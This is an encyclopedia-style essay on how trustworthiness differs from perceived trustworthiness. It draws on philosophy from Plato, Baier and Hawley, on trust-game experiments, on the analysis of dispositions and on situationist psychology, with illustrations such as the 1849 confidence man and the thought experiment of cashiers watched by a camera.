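# Trustworthiness and perceived trustworthiness: how they differ and why they diverge

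## Being trustworthy and being thought trustworthy

Trustworthiness is a person's or organisation's lasting tendency to do what others rightly rely on them to do. Perceived trustworthiness is someone else's judgement of that tendency. The two often agree, but neither guarantees the other. For example, a swindler can have an excellent reputation, and a jury can disbelieve an honest witness. Philosophers have written about the difference since Plato, and psychologists and economists now run experiments on it. The distinction has also recently come up in discussions of AI systems and the companies that build them.

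### Trust, reliance and reputation

Trust is an attitude that one person, the trustor, has toward another, the trustee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, it requires the trustor to accept some vulnerability and to rely on the trustee's competence and his willingness to do what she wants done. The vulnerability is essential because someone with a guarantee would not need to trust.

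Most philosophers hold that trust is more than the kind of reliance people place on chairs or the weather, though they disagree about what more it requires. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because betrayal requires trust and they were merely relying on him. Baier argued that a person who trusts someone counts on that person's goodwill towards her, whereas a person who merely relies on someone may be counting on habit or fear. Katherine Hawley, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* contrasts with Baier's, looks for a commitment instead. For example, if a woman regularly brings too much lunch to work and a colleague eats what she leaves,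 he is relying on her to misjudge the quantity and has no grounds for feeling betrayed when she brings less. He would have grounds if they had an understanding that she would bring lunch for both of them. Theories of trustworthiness divide in much the same way, with some requiring a good motive and others requiring only that the trustee keep commitments.

Surveillance and threats can make people behave reliably even when they aren't trustworthy. Baier imagines shoppers who keep buying from the local shop after somebody has poisoned food on its shelves. They now count on security guards to frighten off the poisoner, which is reliance without trust. Simpson (2023), in *Trust*, adds that deceit and manipulation can also make people reliable without trusting them, but like threats, they stop working once the other person sees through the trick or escapes the threat and no longer has a reason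 to comply. Good conduct under guard is therefore poor evidence of trustworthiness, which depends largely on what someone would do unguarded.

Trust is usually a relation between three things, in which A trusts B to do X. A householder may trust a neighbour to water the plants but not to look after her daughter. Baier preferred to say that A trusts B with some valued thing, and she noticed that this also limits what B may do. A babysitter who decides to repaint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, "however great his good will".

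Some philosophers think the simpler form, A trusts B, comes first. Paul Faulkner points to infants, who trust their mothers without any thought of a task. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust with love, since hardly anyone would analyse Antony's love for Cleopatra as loving her *for* something. They may be right about where trust begins, but comparing a judgement with a fact requires the three-place form, because both must concern the same task. For example, someone can be right to trust a surgeon to operate and right to distrust him to keep accounts.

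Perceived trustworthiness is close to trust but distinct from it. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that Roger Mayer and colleagues published in 1995, in which a trustor judges the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity. How far she then trusts him also depends on her general propensity to trust, and whether she acts on that trust depends on the risk she sees. Two people can therefore judge a man equally trustworthy and only one of them lend him money. People can also place more trust in someone than their judgement of him supports. Parents sometimes lend the car to a teenager they half expect to misuse it, hoping that the trust will make him more responsible, which philosophers call therapeutic trust. Baltes and colleagues note that many software developers use AI assistants despite distrusting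 their accuracy, so counting how often people accept a tool's output does not measure how trustworthy they think it is.

A reputation is a perception that a group shares and its members pass on. It is dangerous partly because it is easy to survey. Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, cites a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists. Those figures describe the respondents' attitudes and are weak evidence of how truthful doctors and journalists are. O'Neill compares inferring trustworthiness from such polls to an advertisement arguing that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. She treats "who is trusted?" and "who is trustworthy?" as separate empirical questions, and considers the second far harder to answer because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness.

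### Four combinations

If a trustee is either trustworthy or not, and a trustor either trusts or distrusts him, there are four cases.

| | Trusted | Distrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | A passer-by who gives a lost traveller correct directions | Tom Robinson, the innocent defendant in *To Kill a Mockingbird* |
| Untrustworthy | William Thompson, New York, May 1849 | William Thompson, New York, July 1849 |

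Baier illustrates how ordinary it is to trust strangers by describing travellers in foreign cities, who ask passers-by for directions and expect them to point the right way or admit that they do not know.

Thompson was the original "confidence man". The New-York Herald's *Arrest of the Confidence Man* (1849) describes his method. A man of genteel appearance, he would walk up to a stranger in the street, talk briefly, and then ask whether the stranger had confidence enough in him to lend him a watch until the next day. Victims took him for an old acquaintance they could not quite place. On 12 May, Thomas McDonald handed over a gold lever watch worth $110. In July, McDonald met him by chance on Liberty Street and fetched a policeman. Thompson need not have changed in the eight weeks between; he moved from one cell of the table to another because McDonald had learned that he was dishonest.

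Tom Robinson, a black man in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, stands trial on a false charge of raping a white woman. He tells the truth, but the jury does not believe him because of racial prejudice. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the case to argue that unjust disbelief wrongs the speaker as a knower. It also harms the listeners, since the jury could have learned what happened from Robinson.

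Thompson's success with the watch is a case of misplaced trust, and the verdict on Robinson is a case of misplaced distrust. Philosophers have written much more about misplaced trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this is probably because they believe it does more harm, but it is not obvious that it does. In O'Neill's example of misplaced distrust, the scare over the MMR vaccine led parents to expose their own and other people's children to measles.

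The table simplifies. Trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees. Distrust is also more than the absence of trust, because most people neither trust nor distrust most strangers they have no dealings with.

### Glaucon's challenge

The best-known attempt to distinguish being just from seeming just is in Book II of Plato's *The Republic*, a dialogue of the fourth century BC. Justice is broader than trustworthiness, but Glaucon, who makes the argument, begins from an account of justice that comes close to it. On this account, which he reports as the common view but does not accept, people would most like to wrong others without being punished, and would least like to be wronged without being able to retaliate. Most of them cannot secure the first or avoid the second, so they agree on laws and covenants and call it just to keep them. The account implies that anyone strong enough to refuse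 this compromise would do so.

To support this, Glaucon tells a story about a shepherd in the service of the king of Lydia who finds a gold ring on a corpse and discovers that turning its setting inwards makes him invisible. The shepherd gets himself sent to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one worn by a just man and the other by an unjust man. He says both would steal and kill as they pleased, which would mean the just man had only behaved justly because he was afraid of getting caught.

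That is a prediction about conduct, and Glaucon offers no evidence for it beyond the listener's own sense of human nature. In his second thought experiment, he compares two lives more carefully to ask which is better. He imagines a perfectly unjust man, so skilled at injustice that he is never found out. This man has the greatest reputation for justice and can talk or force his way out of any slip. Glaucon compares him with a perfectly just man who wishes "to be and not to seem good", but who must have a reputation for the worst injustice until he dies. The unjust man will hold office, marry as he likes and grow rich, while the just man will be flogged, racked and finally impaled. Glaucon asks which of them is happier.

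Glaucon swaps the reputations because a just man usually has a good name, which brings him honours and rewards, so an onlooker cannot tell whether he cares about justice or the rewards. Taking away his good name removes the second motive. Giving it to the unjust man shows how much of the usual benefit of justice comes from reputation alone. Glaucon therefore fills only the two mismatched cells of the table. His brother Adeimantus adds that when parents and tutors tell children to be just, the reasons they give are all about the offices and marriages that come to people with a good name. He asks Socrates to leave reputation out, since otherwise Socrates will be praising only the appearance of justice. Socrates' reply takes up much of the rest of the dialogue.

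The pairing only has to be conceivable to show that being just and seeming just are different. It doesn't show how often real people have one without the other, and no real person is as skilled as Glaucon's villain.

### Well-grounded and justified trust

A trustor has to judge from evidence whether the trustee is trustworthy, so her trust can go right or wrong in two ways. It is well-grounded if the trustee is in fact trustworthy, and justified if it is rational, for instance because good evidence supports it.

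Suppose an employer hires a bookkeeper after reading several years of glowing reports on his work and checking that they look genuine, then finds out much later that he forged them. Her trust was justified by the evidence she had, but it was not well-grounded, because he was untrustworthy. Baltes and colleagues use forged reports of this kind to show that being justified and being well-grounded are independent properties of trust. In the opposite case, an employer hires a bookkeeper because he likes her handwriting, and she turns out to be honest. His trust is unjustified, and it is well-grounded only by luck. McDonald's trust in Thompson was not well-grounded, and it was justified only if a genteel appearance counts as good evidence.

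Mistaken distrust can also be reasonable or unreasonable. Robinson's jurors based theirs only on prejudice, while the neighbours of Glaucon's just man might have excellent reasons for thinking him a criminal and still be wrong.

Whether someone does what he is trusted to do is separate from whether he is trustworthy or thought to be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account on which trust is successful when the trustee does what the trustor entrusted to him, and competent when it comes from a reliable ability to trust the right people. Someone may trust a man with a well-known record of letting people down and find that he comes through this once, while a reliable friend may fail by a fluke. Neither outcome makes the man trustworthy or the friend untrustworthy, and a single result is weak evidence about a person's disposition.

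### The trust game

Economists have a standard laboratory game for studying both the trustor and the trustee. Most later experiments follow the version that *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced as the investment game. Two strangers each receive $10. The trustor decides how much of hers to send to the trustee, from nothing to the full $10. The experimenter triples whatever she sends. The trustee then decides how much to send back, and the game ends.

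Suppose the trustor sends $6. She has $4 left, and the trustee has $28, his own $10 plus the tripled $18. If he returns $9, she finishes with $13 and he finishes with $19, both more than the $10 they started with. If he returns nothing, she finishes with $4 and he keeps $28. In general, when she sends *x* and he returns *y*, she ends with 10 − *x* + *y* and he ends with 10 + 3*x* − *y*. She gains only if *y* is larger than *x*, meaning he returns more than a third of the tripled sum.

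The trustee keeps whatever he doesn't return, so a purely selfish trustee returns nothing. A trustor who expects this sends nothing. Each then leaves with $10, although together they could have had $40.

In the trust game, researchers usually measure trust by the amount the trustor sends and trustworthiness by the share the trustee returns (Duncan, Sganzerla and colleagues, 2025, *Trust learning in the repeated trust game*). The players meet only once in the one-shot game, but in the repeated game they play several rounds, so the trustor can learn from what the trustee has done before.

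Berg and colleagues ran the one-shot game with complete anonymity, as a small-scale version of the shepherd's ring. This ruled out reputation, contracts and punishment as reasons to return money. EconPort's handbook page on the experiment, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, reports that 30 of 32 trustors sent something, and the average was $5.16. Of the 28 trustees whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned a dollar or nothing, and 12 returned more than their partner had sent. Trustors lost about 50 cents on average. Contrary to Glaucon's prediction, many trustees returned money when nobody could identify them, but just as many behaved as he predicted, and only a few dollars were at stake.

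*The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) reports a later study in which 7,236 people in six countries played the game. Trustors sent 60% of their endowment on average. Trustees returned 34% of everything they held, including their own starting money. Counted this way, a return of 25% is always enough to repay the trustor. The best predictor of how much people sent, and of how much they returned, was how much they gave away in a dictator game, in which one player decides whether to share money with another who has no say. Some of what looks like trust or trustworthiness in these experiments is therefore generosity or a taste for fairness.

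Two details of that study help separate trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness. The researchers asked each player how much she expected to get back if she sent 5 of her 10 units. Her answer is a closer measure of perceived trustworthiness than the amount she sent, which also reflects her generosity and appetite for risk. They also had each trustee state in advance what he would return for every possible amount from 0 to 10. This set of responses, most of them to amounts that were never sent, comes closer to measuring a disposition than a single payment does. Even then, a trustee who keeps everything has broken no promise, since the game tests whether he honours an unspoken expectation.

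## Trustworthiness as a disposition to keep known rules

A stricter definition of trustworthiness than the one behind the trust game starts from a rule that the trustor and the trustee both know and the trustee could break, such as a promise, a law or a term of employment. The trustee's trustworthiness with respect to that rule is how likely he is to keep it across all the circumstances in which it applies, including those that never arise.

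Let *p*(*c*) be the probability that he would keep the rule in circumstance *c*, and let *w*(*c*) be the weight of that circumstance, with the weights summing to 1. His trustworthiness with respect to the rule is the sum of *w*(*c*) × *p*(*c*) over all circumstances, which is at most 1.

This narrows the definition defended in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023), on which trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation* (Simion and Willard-Kyle, 2023) illustrates the same idea with washing-up. George generally does the dishes when he ought to, but he may not if the Eurovision final is on or he has nearly finished a book. Ann might skip them for Eurovision but not for a book. Suppose both always give in to their temptations, the final falls on one evening in a hundred, and each of them is close to the end of a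 book on nine others. If every evening counts equally, George scores 0.90 and Ann 0.99.

Ann ranks as more trustworthy than George under any weights that count the book evenings, because she washes up whenever he would and on some evenings when he wouldn't. The choice of weights matters more when two people fail in different situations. If one cashier would steal only large sums and another only small change, a trustor has to decide which kind of theft worries her more before she can rank them.

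The score someone needs before people call them trustworthy also varies. Simion and Willard-Kyle point out that the standard for washing up is higher if Ann and George are professional dishwashers than if they are someone's teenage children.

### Knowing the rule and being able to keep it

The rule has to be known because people can't honour a rule they have never heard of, even if they happen to act in line with it. For example, if a woman regularly brings too much lunch to work and a colleague eats the extra, she feeds the colleague reliably, but she isn't keeping a rule, because they have no understanding about it.

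A person can know a rule without knowing that somebody is relying on her to keep it. Some philosophers, including Karen Jones, think that a trustworthy person responds to someone's counting on her, so she has to be aware of it. Katherine Hawley disagreed. In her example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a girl's friend promises to take her home from a party, and the girl's parent relies on that promise. The friend may not know that the parent is relying on her, but she knows what she promised, which is enough for the rule-keeping definition.

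A person doesn't become trustworthy by avoiding learning the rules. A driver who never looks at speed limits is still breaking a rule he knows, because he knows that drivers have to look.

Trustworthiness depends on competence as well as will, since a person who means to keep a rule will still break it if she lacks the ability to keep it. Banu's *Whom Do We Trust?* divides competence into the necessary skill and the judgement to apply it to the task at hand. A colleague with long experience and many finished projects may have plenty of skill but be unable to adapt it to a new project. Hawley added that a trustworthy person takes care over which commitments she makes. Someone who promises to help five friends move house on the same Saturday has already gone wrong by making those promises, however willing she is to keep them.

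Competence is itself a disposition, and a person can keep it in circumstances where she can't use it. Carter, in *On Behalf of a Bi-Level Account of Trust*, imagines a skilled prosecutor who has been drugged and locked in the courthouse basement without her papers. She would lose her case, but so would an incompetent lawyer in the same position. The prosecutor is still more competent, because she would do better than the other lawyer if both were sober and in court with the papers.

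### Masks and mimics

On the simplest analysis of dispositions, a glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out several well-known counterexamples. A fragile glass inside good packing wouldn't break if struck, yet it seems just as fragile. The packing is a mask, something that stops a disposition from showing. A mimic produces the behaviour without the disposition. In David Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but if anyone struck it, a nearby man who hates styrofoam would hear the distinctive sound and come and tear the dish apart.

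Human honesty can be masked or mimicked too. If an honest man is robbed on his way to repay a loan, the robbery masks his honesty. A thief who pays for his groceries because a guard is watching mimics an honest customer. Simion and Willard-Kyle give another example, in which George agrees to look after a dog and the dog is fine only because his parents go to great lengths to make sure he does it. In *Trust and Trustworthiness*, Carter adds the case of a trustworthy borrower who, on one occasion, repays a loan under threat. Because the threat explains the payment, it is poor evidence of his honesty.

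Some philosophers deny that these are counterexamples. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen say that the glass in its packing is no longer disposed to break when struck, only when struck *without the packing*. Similarly, one could say that the thief is disposed to pay only when a guard is watching. Stating the circumstances removes much of the disagreement, which is one reason to include a range of circumstances in the definition of trustworthiness.

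Defining trustworthiness as a disposition to keep known rules across a range of circumstances doesn't settle which circumstances belong in the range. Lewis held that a thing's dispositions depend on its own properties and not on its surroundings, so two identical glasses are equally fragile even if only one is in a box. Similarly, it would be odd to call a thief in a guarded shop more trustworthy than an otherwise identical thief in an unguarded one. The range for both thieves therefore has to include unguarded shops, wherever each thief is.

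A third kind of counterexample is the fink, which changes the disposition at the moment of testing. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device attached to a dead electrical wire that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes the wire live. A fink can also remove a disposition, and people may be prone to this kind of change. A clerk might be honest until his employer gives him the keys to the safe, and then become greedy because he has them. He may have been honest until then, but that doesn't help the employer, who wanted to know what he would do with the keys.

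David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed an analysis that handles masks, mimics and finks together. On their view, a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which it is struck. Cases with packing or an angry listener are a few among many. The definition of trustworthiness above has the same form and the same main difficulty. There are infinitely many possible cases and no agreed way to count or weigh them, so nobody can calculate a real person's score. The definition still clarifies how two people with the same history might differ.

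### One record, several dispositions

Suppose a cashier has handed in the right money on each of 200 working days. The camera above the till was always on, and the takings were never large. At least four kinds of cashier could have produced that record.

| | Camera on, ordinary takings | Camera off | Very large takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| Ben | Honest | Steals | Honest |
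| Carla | Honest | Honest | Steals |
| Dan | Honest | Steals | Steals |

All 200 days belong in the first column, where the cashiers are the same. The *Dispositions* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes more generally that things can differ in their dispositions just because of what they *would* do. With two untested circumstances there are four kinds of cashier, and with ten there are 1,024 (2¹⁰), even if each cashier always acts the same way in the same circumstance.

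A clean record can also be due to chance, even in the circumstances it covers. A cashier with a 1 in 200 chance of stealing each day would steal nothing in 200 days about 37% of the time. The record does rule out many kinds of cashier, including any who would steal most weeks under a camera. But to conclude that the cashier is Anna, her employer also has to assume that people who are honest in one setting are usually honest in others, which needs separate evidence.

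### Does motive matter?

The rule-keeping definition leaves out the trustee's motive for keeping the rule. Many philosophers think it should include one, though they disagree about which.

Russell Hardin explained trustworthiness in terms of self-interest. On his account, a trustworthy person wants his relationship with the trustor to continue, so he treats her interests as part of his own, which Hardin called encapsulating them. For instance, a garage owner who hopes to see a customer again next year has a reason to fix her brakes properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects with the case of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well, but only because he wants to keep them around so that he can daydream about having sex with them. He is trustworthy on Hardin's account, because he wants the relationship to last and looks after most of their interests,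 but the women would disagree if they knew his motive.

A defender of Hardin could reply that trust concerns particular tasks, and that the employer is trustworthy about paying wages even if he isn't about respecting his staff. That seems right about the wages, but it doesn't answer the women's complaint, which is about why he treats them well.

Their complaint could be partly a prediction. An employer with that motive might well mistreat a woman who stopped attracting him. The rule-keeping definition already counts this against him, because the range of circumstances it covers includes his losing interest in her. But suppose he would treat everyone properly whatever happened. Anyone who still calls him untrustworthy must think that motive matters in itself, not only as a guide to what he will do.

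Annette Baier's goodwill account, which the *Trust* entry contrasts with Hardin's, excludes the employer for that reason. The usual objection is that goodwill isn't necessary, since people trust strangers without assuming the strangers care about them. Jones at first replied by widening goodwill to include conscientiousness as well as friendly feeling. She later gave this up because she worried that so broad a notion was "a meaningless catchall" for any positive motive.

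Richard Holton objected that goodwill isn't sufficient either, because a confidence trickster relies on his victim's kindness without trusting her. Zac Cogley answered that trusting someone includes believing that they *owe* you goodwill, and the trickster doesn't believe this of his victim. Baier's position may be less strict than this debate implies. Shemmer (2025), in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, reads her as holding that no particular motive is necessary as long as the motives for keeping trust outweigh the motives for breaking it. If so, the strength of the motives matters more to her than their kind, which brings her closer to the rule-keeping definition.

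Nancy Potter requires more than a motive, because she treats full trustworthiness as a virtue in Aristotle's sense, a settled part of someone's character that leads her to take care of what others entrust to her, neither too much nor too little. Potter distinguishes this from specific trustworthiness, which holds only within particular relationships. Jones, who also thinks that trustworthy people signal what others can rely on them for, objects that trustworthiness can't be a virtue. If it were, untrustworthiness would be a vice, and nobody is ever required to show a vice. Yet when two people count on someone to do incompatible things, she has to be untrustworthy to one of them. Potter could reply that she disappoints somebody's trust without being untrustworthy, or that she is untrustworthy only in the specific sense. With either reply, Potter can still call full trustworthiness a virtue,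 but she has to accept that a fully trustworthy person will sometimes fail people who relied on her.

Hawley dropped the requirement that a trustworthy person act from a particular motive. Metapsychology's review of her 2019 book, *How To Be Trustworthy*, quotes her view that "to be trustworthy is to live up to one's commitments". In her view, these commitments may be explicit or implicit, welcome or unwelcome, and a person who meets them out of vanity is as trustworthy as one who meets them out of love.

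Kirton, in *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security*, objects to this account with the case of a navy veteran whose ship had sunk. The survivors had been in the water for about twelve hours when a destroyer arrived. It took the officers first, although they were relatively safe in lifeboats. The eight or nine enlisted men clinging to the veteran's raft waited another six or seven hours, and some of them drowned. The rescuers had followed a procedure the veteran knew about, but he still felt betrayed, and that upset him more than the enemy attack had. Kirton concludes that people can trust others to do something they haven't committed to doing, or have even committed to not doing.

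Kirton considers three replies that Hawley's defenders could make. The first is that the veteran felt betrayed but wasn't. Kirton answers that a theory of trust has to explain the feeling of betrayal whether or not it is deserved. The second is that the navy had an implicit commitment to save him. Kirton answers that inventing a commitment to fit the veteran's feelings is ad hoc, especially when an explicit one overrode it. The third is that the veteran wrongly believed the navy had an implicit commitment to save him, but Kirton says he understood the procedure.

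That may be a fair demand on a theory of trust, but it is much less damaging to a theory of trustworthiness. Kirton himself accepts that nobody could hold the rescuers accountable for betraying the veteran. They were trustworthy in following the procedure, but the procedure itself was terrible.

Simion and Kelp object that, because Hawley defines trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments, someone who never commits to anything seems to qualify as trustworthy. So does someone who fails to make a commitment he ought to have made. Hawley replied that people take on many commitments indirectly, by entering roles and relationships, including commitments to make further ones. A new doctor, for example, can't escape the duties of the job by declining to promise anything. Simion and Kelp, who are mainly interested in AI, argue that this reply doesn't carry over to machines. The reply works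 fairly well for people, but it doesn't cover someone who has no roles and promises nothing.

Basing trustworthiness on obligations better handles the case of a man who has no rules to keep. Simion and Willard-Kyle note that a person with no obligation to do something can be trustworthy about doing it only in a trivial sense. Likewise, under the rule-keeping definition, the man has no score rather than a perfect one.

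Simion and Kelp's account also ignores motive, so the objection to Hardin from the employer example applies to it too. Kelsall (2022), in *'Trusting-to' and 'Trusting-as'*, sharpens the objection with characters from *Dracula*. Renfield obeys Count Dracula out of fear and a desire for immortality, and nothing could overcome those motives. Van Helsing is a loyal friend to Mina and Jonathan Harker, but he might abandon them in some very unlikely situation. Judged by conduct alone, Renfield is more trustworthy than Van Helsing, which seems wrong to many people.

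Renfield differs from the thief in front of the guard, so comparing them doesn't help. The thief would steal if the guard left, whereas Renfield is afraid wherever he goes. Kelsall, who defends accounts based on conduct, answers that people always trust someone *as* something, such as a friend or a colleague, and that whether motive matters depends on this relationship. Mina trusts Van Helsing as a friend, which includes expecting him to care about her. Dracula wants obedience from a servant and gets it. The rule-keeping definition can adopt this answer without requiring a particular motive in every case, because caring about one's friends is arguably a known rule of friendship. Renfield is then very trustworthy as a servant but would make a bad friend.

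### Conflicting rules, bad rules and the letter of a rule

The definition gives the trustee a separate score for each rule, which helps when rules conflict. In Shemmer's example, a couple ask a friend to look after their baby for two hours. He agrees but warns them that he has to catch a train half an hour after that for an important meeting. They don't come back in time. If he stays, he fails the people at the meeting, and if he hands the baby to a neighbour he hardly knows, he may fail the parents. When everyone knows which rule comes first, breaking the lesser one is better described as using an exception it always had. When there is no known priority, even the most conscientious person will break one of the rules. That lowers his score for that rule, but a low score isn't a vice, so Jones's objection to Potter doesn't apply to this definition.

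Bad rules are a harder case. Simion and Willard-Kyle accept that a professional thief could be perfectly trustworthy in fulfilling contracts to supply stolen goods, while not being a trustworthy person overall. Shemmer uses an example from *The Godfather*, in which Michael Corleone sends Al Neri to kill Don Barzini, and supposes that a police car turns up and prevents the murder. Morally, Neri ought to tell the police about the plan, but doing so would hardly be trustworthy. Shemmer takes this to count against accounts based on obligations too, if Neri's only obligations are moral ones. Defenders of those accounts can reply that Corleone created a further obligation by entrusting Neri with the job. Shemmer answers that they then have to explain what such obligations require.

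On the rule-keeping definition, Neri is both trustworthy with respect to Corleone's orders and very untrustworthy with respect to the law against murder, which Barzini and everybody else rely on him to keep. But trustworthiness in the ordinary sense depends on what others *rightly* rely on someone to do, and nobody rightly relies on a man to commit murder. So deciding which rules count towards a person's overall trustworthiness takes a moral judgement that the definition doesn't supply.

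The last difficulty is that someone can follow a rule to the letter and still defeat its purpose. In one of Shemmer's examples, Limor gives Deedee a package to deliver and tells her to bring it back if she can't deliver it. On the way, somebody breaks into Deedee's car and attaches a time bomb to the package, and she has just enough time to return it to Limor before it explodes. Returning it would follow her instructions exactly. A policy of doing as much of the task as possible is no safer. In another example, a boss wants four pastries for four important guests, but the only bakery in town has three left. Buying three would insult one of the guests, so it is better to buy none.

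Hawley answered that trustworthy people honour the spirit of their commitments. If both sides know what a rule is for, that purpose can count as part of the known rule, and Deedee breaks the rule by bringing back the bomb. Shemmer objects that the spirit of a commitment often leaves too much open. It rules out selling the baby but doesn't settle whether to miss the train. He proposes that when the instructions don't cover a situation, the trustee should do what the trustor would have wanted, given her aim, if she had foreseen it. For example, suppose Limor asks Deedee for yogurt with 3% fat, and the shop has only 5% and fat-free, which Limor dislikes. Deedee should buy the 5%, even if fat-free would be better for Limor's health.

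With this principle, the definition fits the cases better but is harder to apply. Two honest people can agree on the wording of a promise but disagree about its purpose, and then they will also disagree about whether anyone has broken it.

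## Whether trustworthiness is a stable trait

Since the 1920s, psychologists have tested whether people who are honest in one setting are also honest in others, and have found less consistency than most people expect. If there were no consistency at all, people would have only separate habits for separate settings, and no general trustworthiness for others to perceive.

People sometimes contrast a person's reputation with her "innate" trustworthiness. "Innate" can mean inborn, or it can mean internal to the person, whatever its origin. A person's command of French is internal but learned, and her honesty can be too, whether she learned it from her grandmother or acquired it at forty after time in prison. The distinction between being trustworthy and being thought trustworthy only requires trustworthiness to be internal, so that it doesn't change whenever other people's opinions do. Whether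 it is also inborn is a separate question, which researchers have studied using twins.

### The situationist challenge

Hartshorne and May (*Studies in deceit*, 1928, reprinted in 1975) gave schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. A child's honesty in one setting poorly predicted their honesty in another.

*Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris, 1998) cites a correlation of 0.23 between people's honesty in one situation and in the next. A correlation is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one rises exactly in step with the other. Suppose Alice behaves more honestly than Bob today. If honesty scores follow a bell curve and *r* is the correlation, the chance that she also behaves more honestly than Bob in the next situation is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. With *r* = 0.23, the chance is 57%, not much better than a coin toss. When the psychologists Ziva Kunda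 and Richard Nisbett asked people to estimate this chance, the typical answer was about 80%, which would require a correlation of about 0.81.

Doris and the philosopher Gilbert Harman used results like these against virtue ethics, the tradition in moral philosophy that centers on good character. They attacked the idea of global traits. Someone with a global trait of honesty would behave honestly both when the same situation recurs and across very different situations, including ones with strong temptations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) reconstructs their argument as follows. If most people had global traits, experiments would show most people behaving accordingly. Experiments instead show that trivial changes in circumstances alter what people do, so most people probably don't have them.

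Their best-known examples concern compassion. In one experiment, a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a phone booth. Of the 16 who had just found a dime in the coin slot, 14 helped her, compared with 1 of the 25 who hadn't. Other researchers have had trouble replicating that result, though many studies have found that a good mood makes people more helpful. In another experiment, Stanley Milgram told participants to give a man in the next room what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In one standard version, 65% of participants went all the way to 450 volts, whereas people who only heard about the procedure predicted that at most 1 or 2% would.

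These experiments are weaker evidence about trustworthiness than about compassion. The people leaving the phone booth had not promised to pick up a stranger's papers. Milgram's participants had agreed to help with an experiment, so those who carried on were arguably keeping that commitment, though they violated a much more important duty. The same problem affects a third often-cited experiment, in which 63% of unhurried passers-by but only 10% of hurried ones helped a man who seemed to be in distress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* notes that the hurried ones were on their way to give a talk they had agreed to give. Hartshorne and May's work is more relevant because a child who cheats on a test knows the rule.

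Philosophers often overstate Harman's and Doris's views by reporting them as claiming that character traits don't exist. Harman once suggested that there might be no such thing as character, but in 2009 he wrote that social psychology doesn't demonstrate this. Doris has always accepted what he calls local traits, which are stable tendencies tied to narrow kinds of situation. Ben, the imaginary cashier who is honest on camera and steals off it, has two such traits. All the main parties now agree that behaviour depends on both the person and the situation, but they still disagree about how broad most people's traits are.

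### Averages and single acts

The psychologist Seymour Epstein replied to the situationists that a single act is a bad measure of a person, much as a single exam question is a bad measure of a student. Luck and mood affect each act, but their effects tend to cancel out over many acts, so the average is much more stable.

A standard formula in psychological testing shows how much difference this makes. If any two acts correlate at *r*, the average of *n* acts correlates with the average of another *n* at *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The table applies the formula to *r* = 0.23 and also gives the correlation between the average of *n* acts and one further act.

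| Acts observed | Correlation with the average of as many further acts | Correlation with one further act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

An observer who has seen ten acts by each of two people can predict fairly well which of them will be more honest over the next ten. But however long she watches, the last column never rises above 0.48, the square root of 0.23. Even at that limit, she would have only about a 66% chance of predicting which of the two will be more honest on the next occasion.

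Doris made much the same objection to Epstein, who had admitted that predicting a particular act in a particular situation is "usually hopeless". Both have a point, and whose matters more depends on what the trustor is relying on. A shop that employs a cashier for years mostly cares about his average conduct, but someone who hands her life savings to an adviser cares about one decision, so a good average is much less reassuring to her.

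The rule-keeping definition treats trustworthiness as an average over circumstances, so Epstein's reply shows that trustworthiness in this sense exists, but not that an ordinary track record measures it. The formula assumes that the observer has sampled many different situations, whereas the cashier's 200 days on camera were all the same kind of situation. Doris also points out that good behaviour across undemanding situations is poor evidence of virtue.

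*Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) reports that when people play the same economic game twice, their choices correlate at around 0.70 to 0.80. Between different games, the correlation is around 0.40. People are therefore quite consistent when a situation recurs and noticeably less so when it changes, even if both situations are laboratory games about sharing money.

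### Guilt-proneness and other traits

Levine, Bitterly and colleagues, in *Who Is Trustworthy?* (2018), argued that researchers had mostly studied what makes people trusting and had neglected what makes them trustworthy. They defined trustworthiness as a propensity to fulfil another person's positive expectations, which is broader than keeping known rules because the expectations can be unspoken. In six studies, they tested whether trustworthiness goes with guilt-proneness, the tendency to expect to feel guilty about doing wrong. One question they used to measure guilt-proneness asks people to imagine breaking the office photocopier out of frustration and leaving without telling anyone, then to rate how likely they would be to feel bad about it.

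In the first study, 401 adults played a simplified trust game online. Each learned that another player had passed them $1, which had grown to $2.50, and chose whether to keep it all or return half. Among the quarter or so with the highest scores on one guilt-proneness scale, 65% returned half, compared with 36% of those with the lowest scores. This gap looks large partly because it compares the two extremes. Across all participants, the correlation between guilt-proneness and returning half was 0.23.

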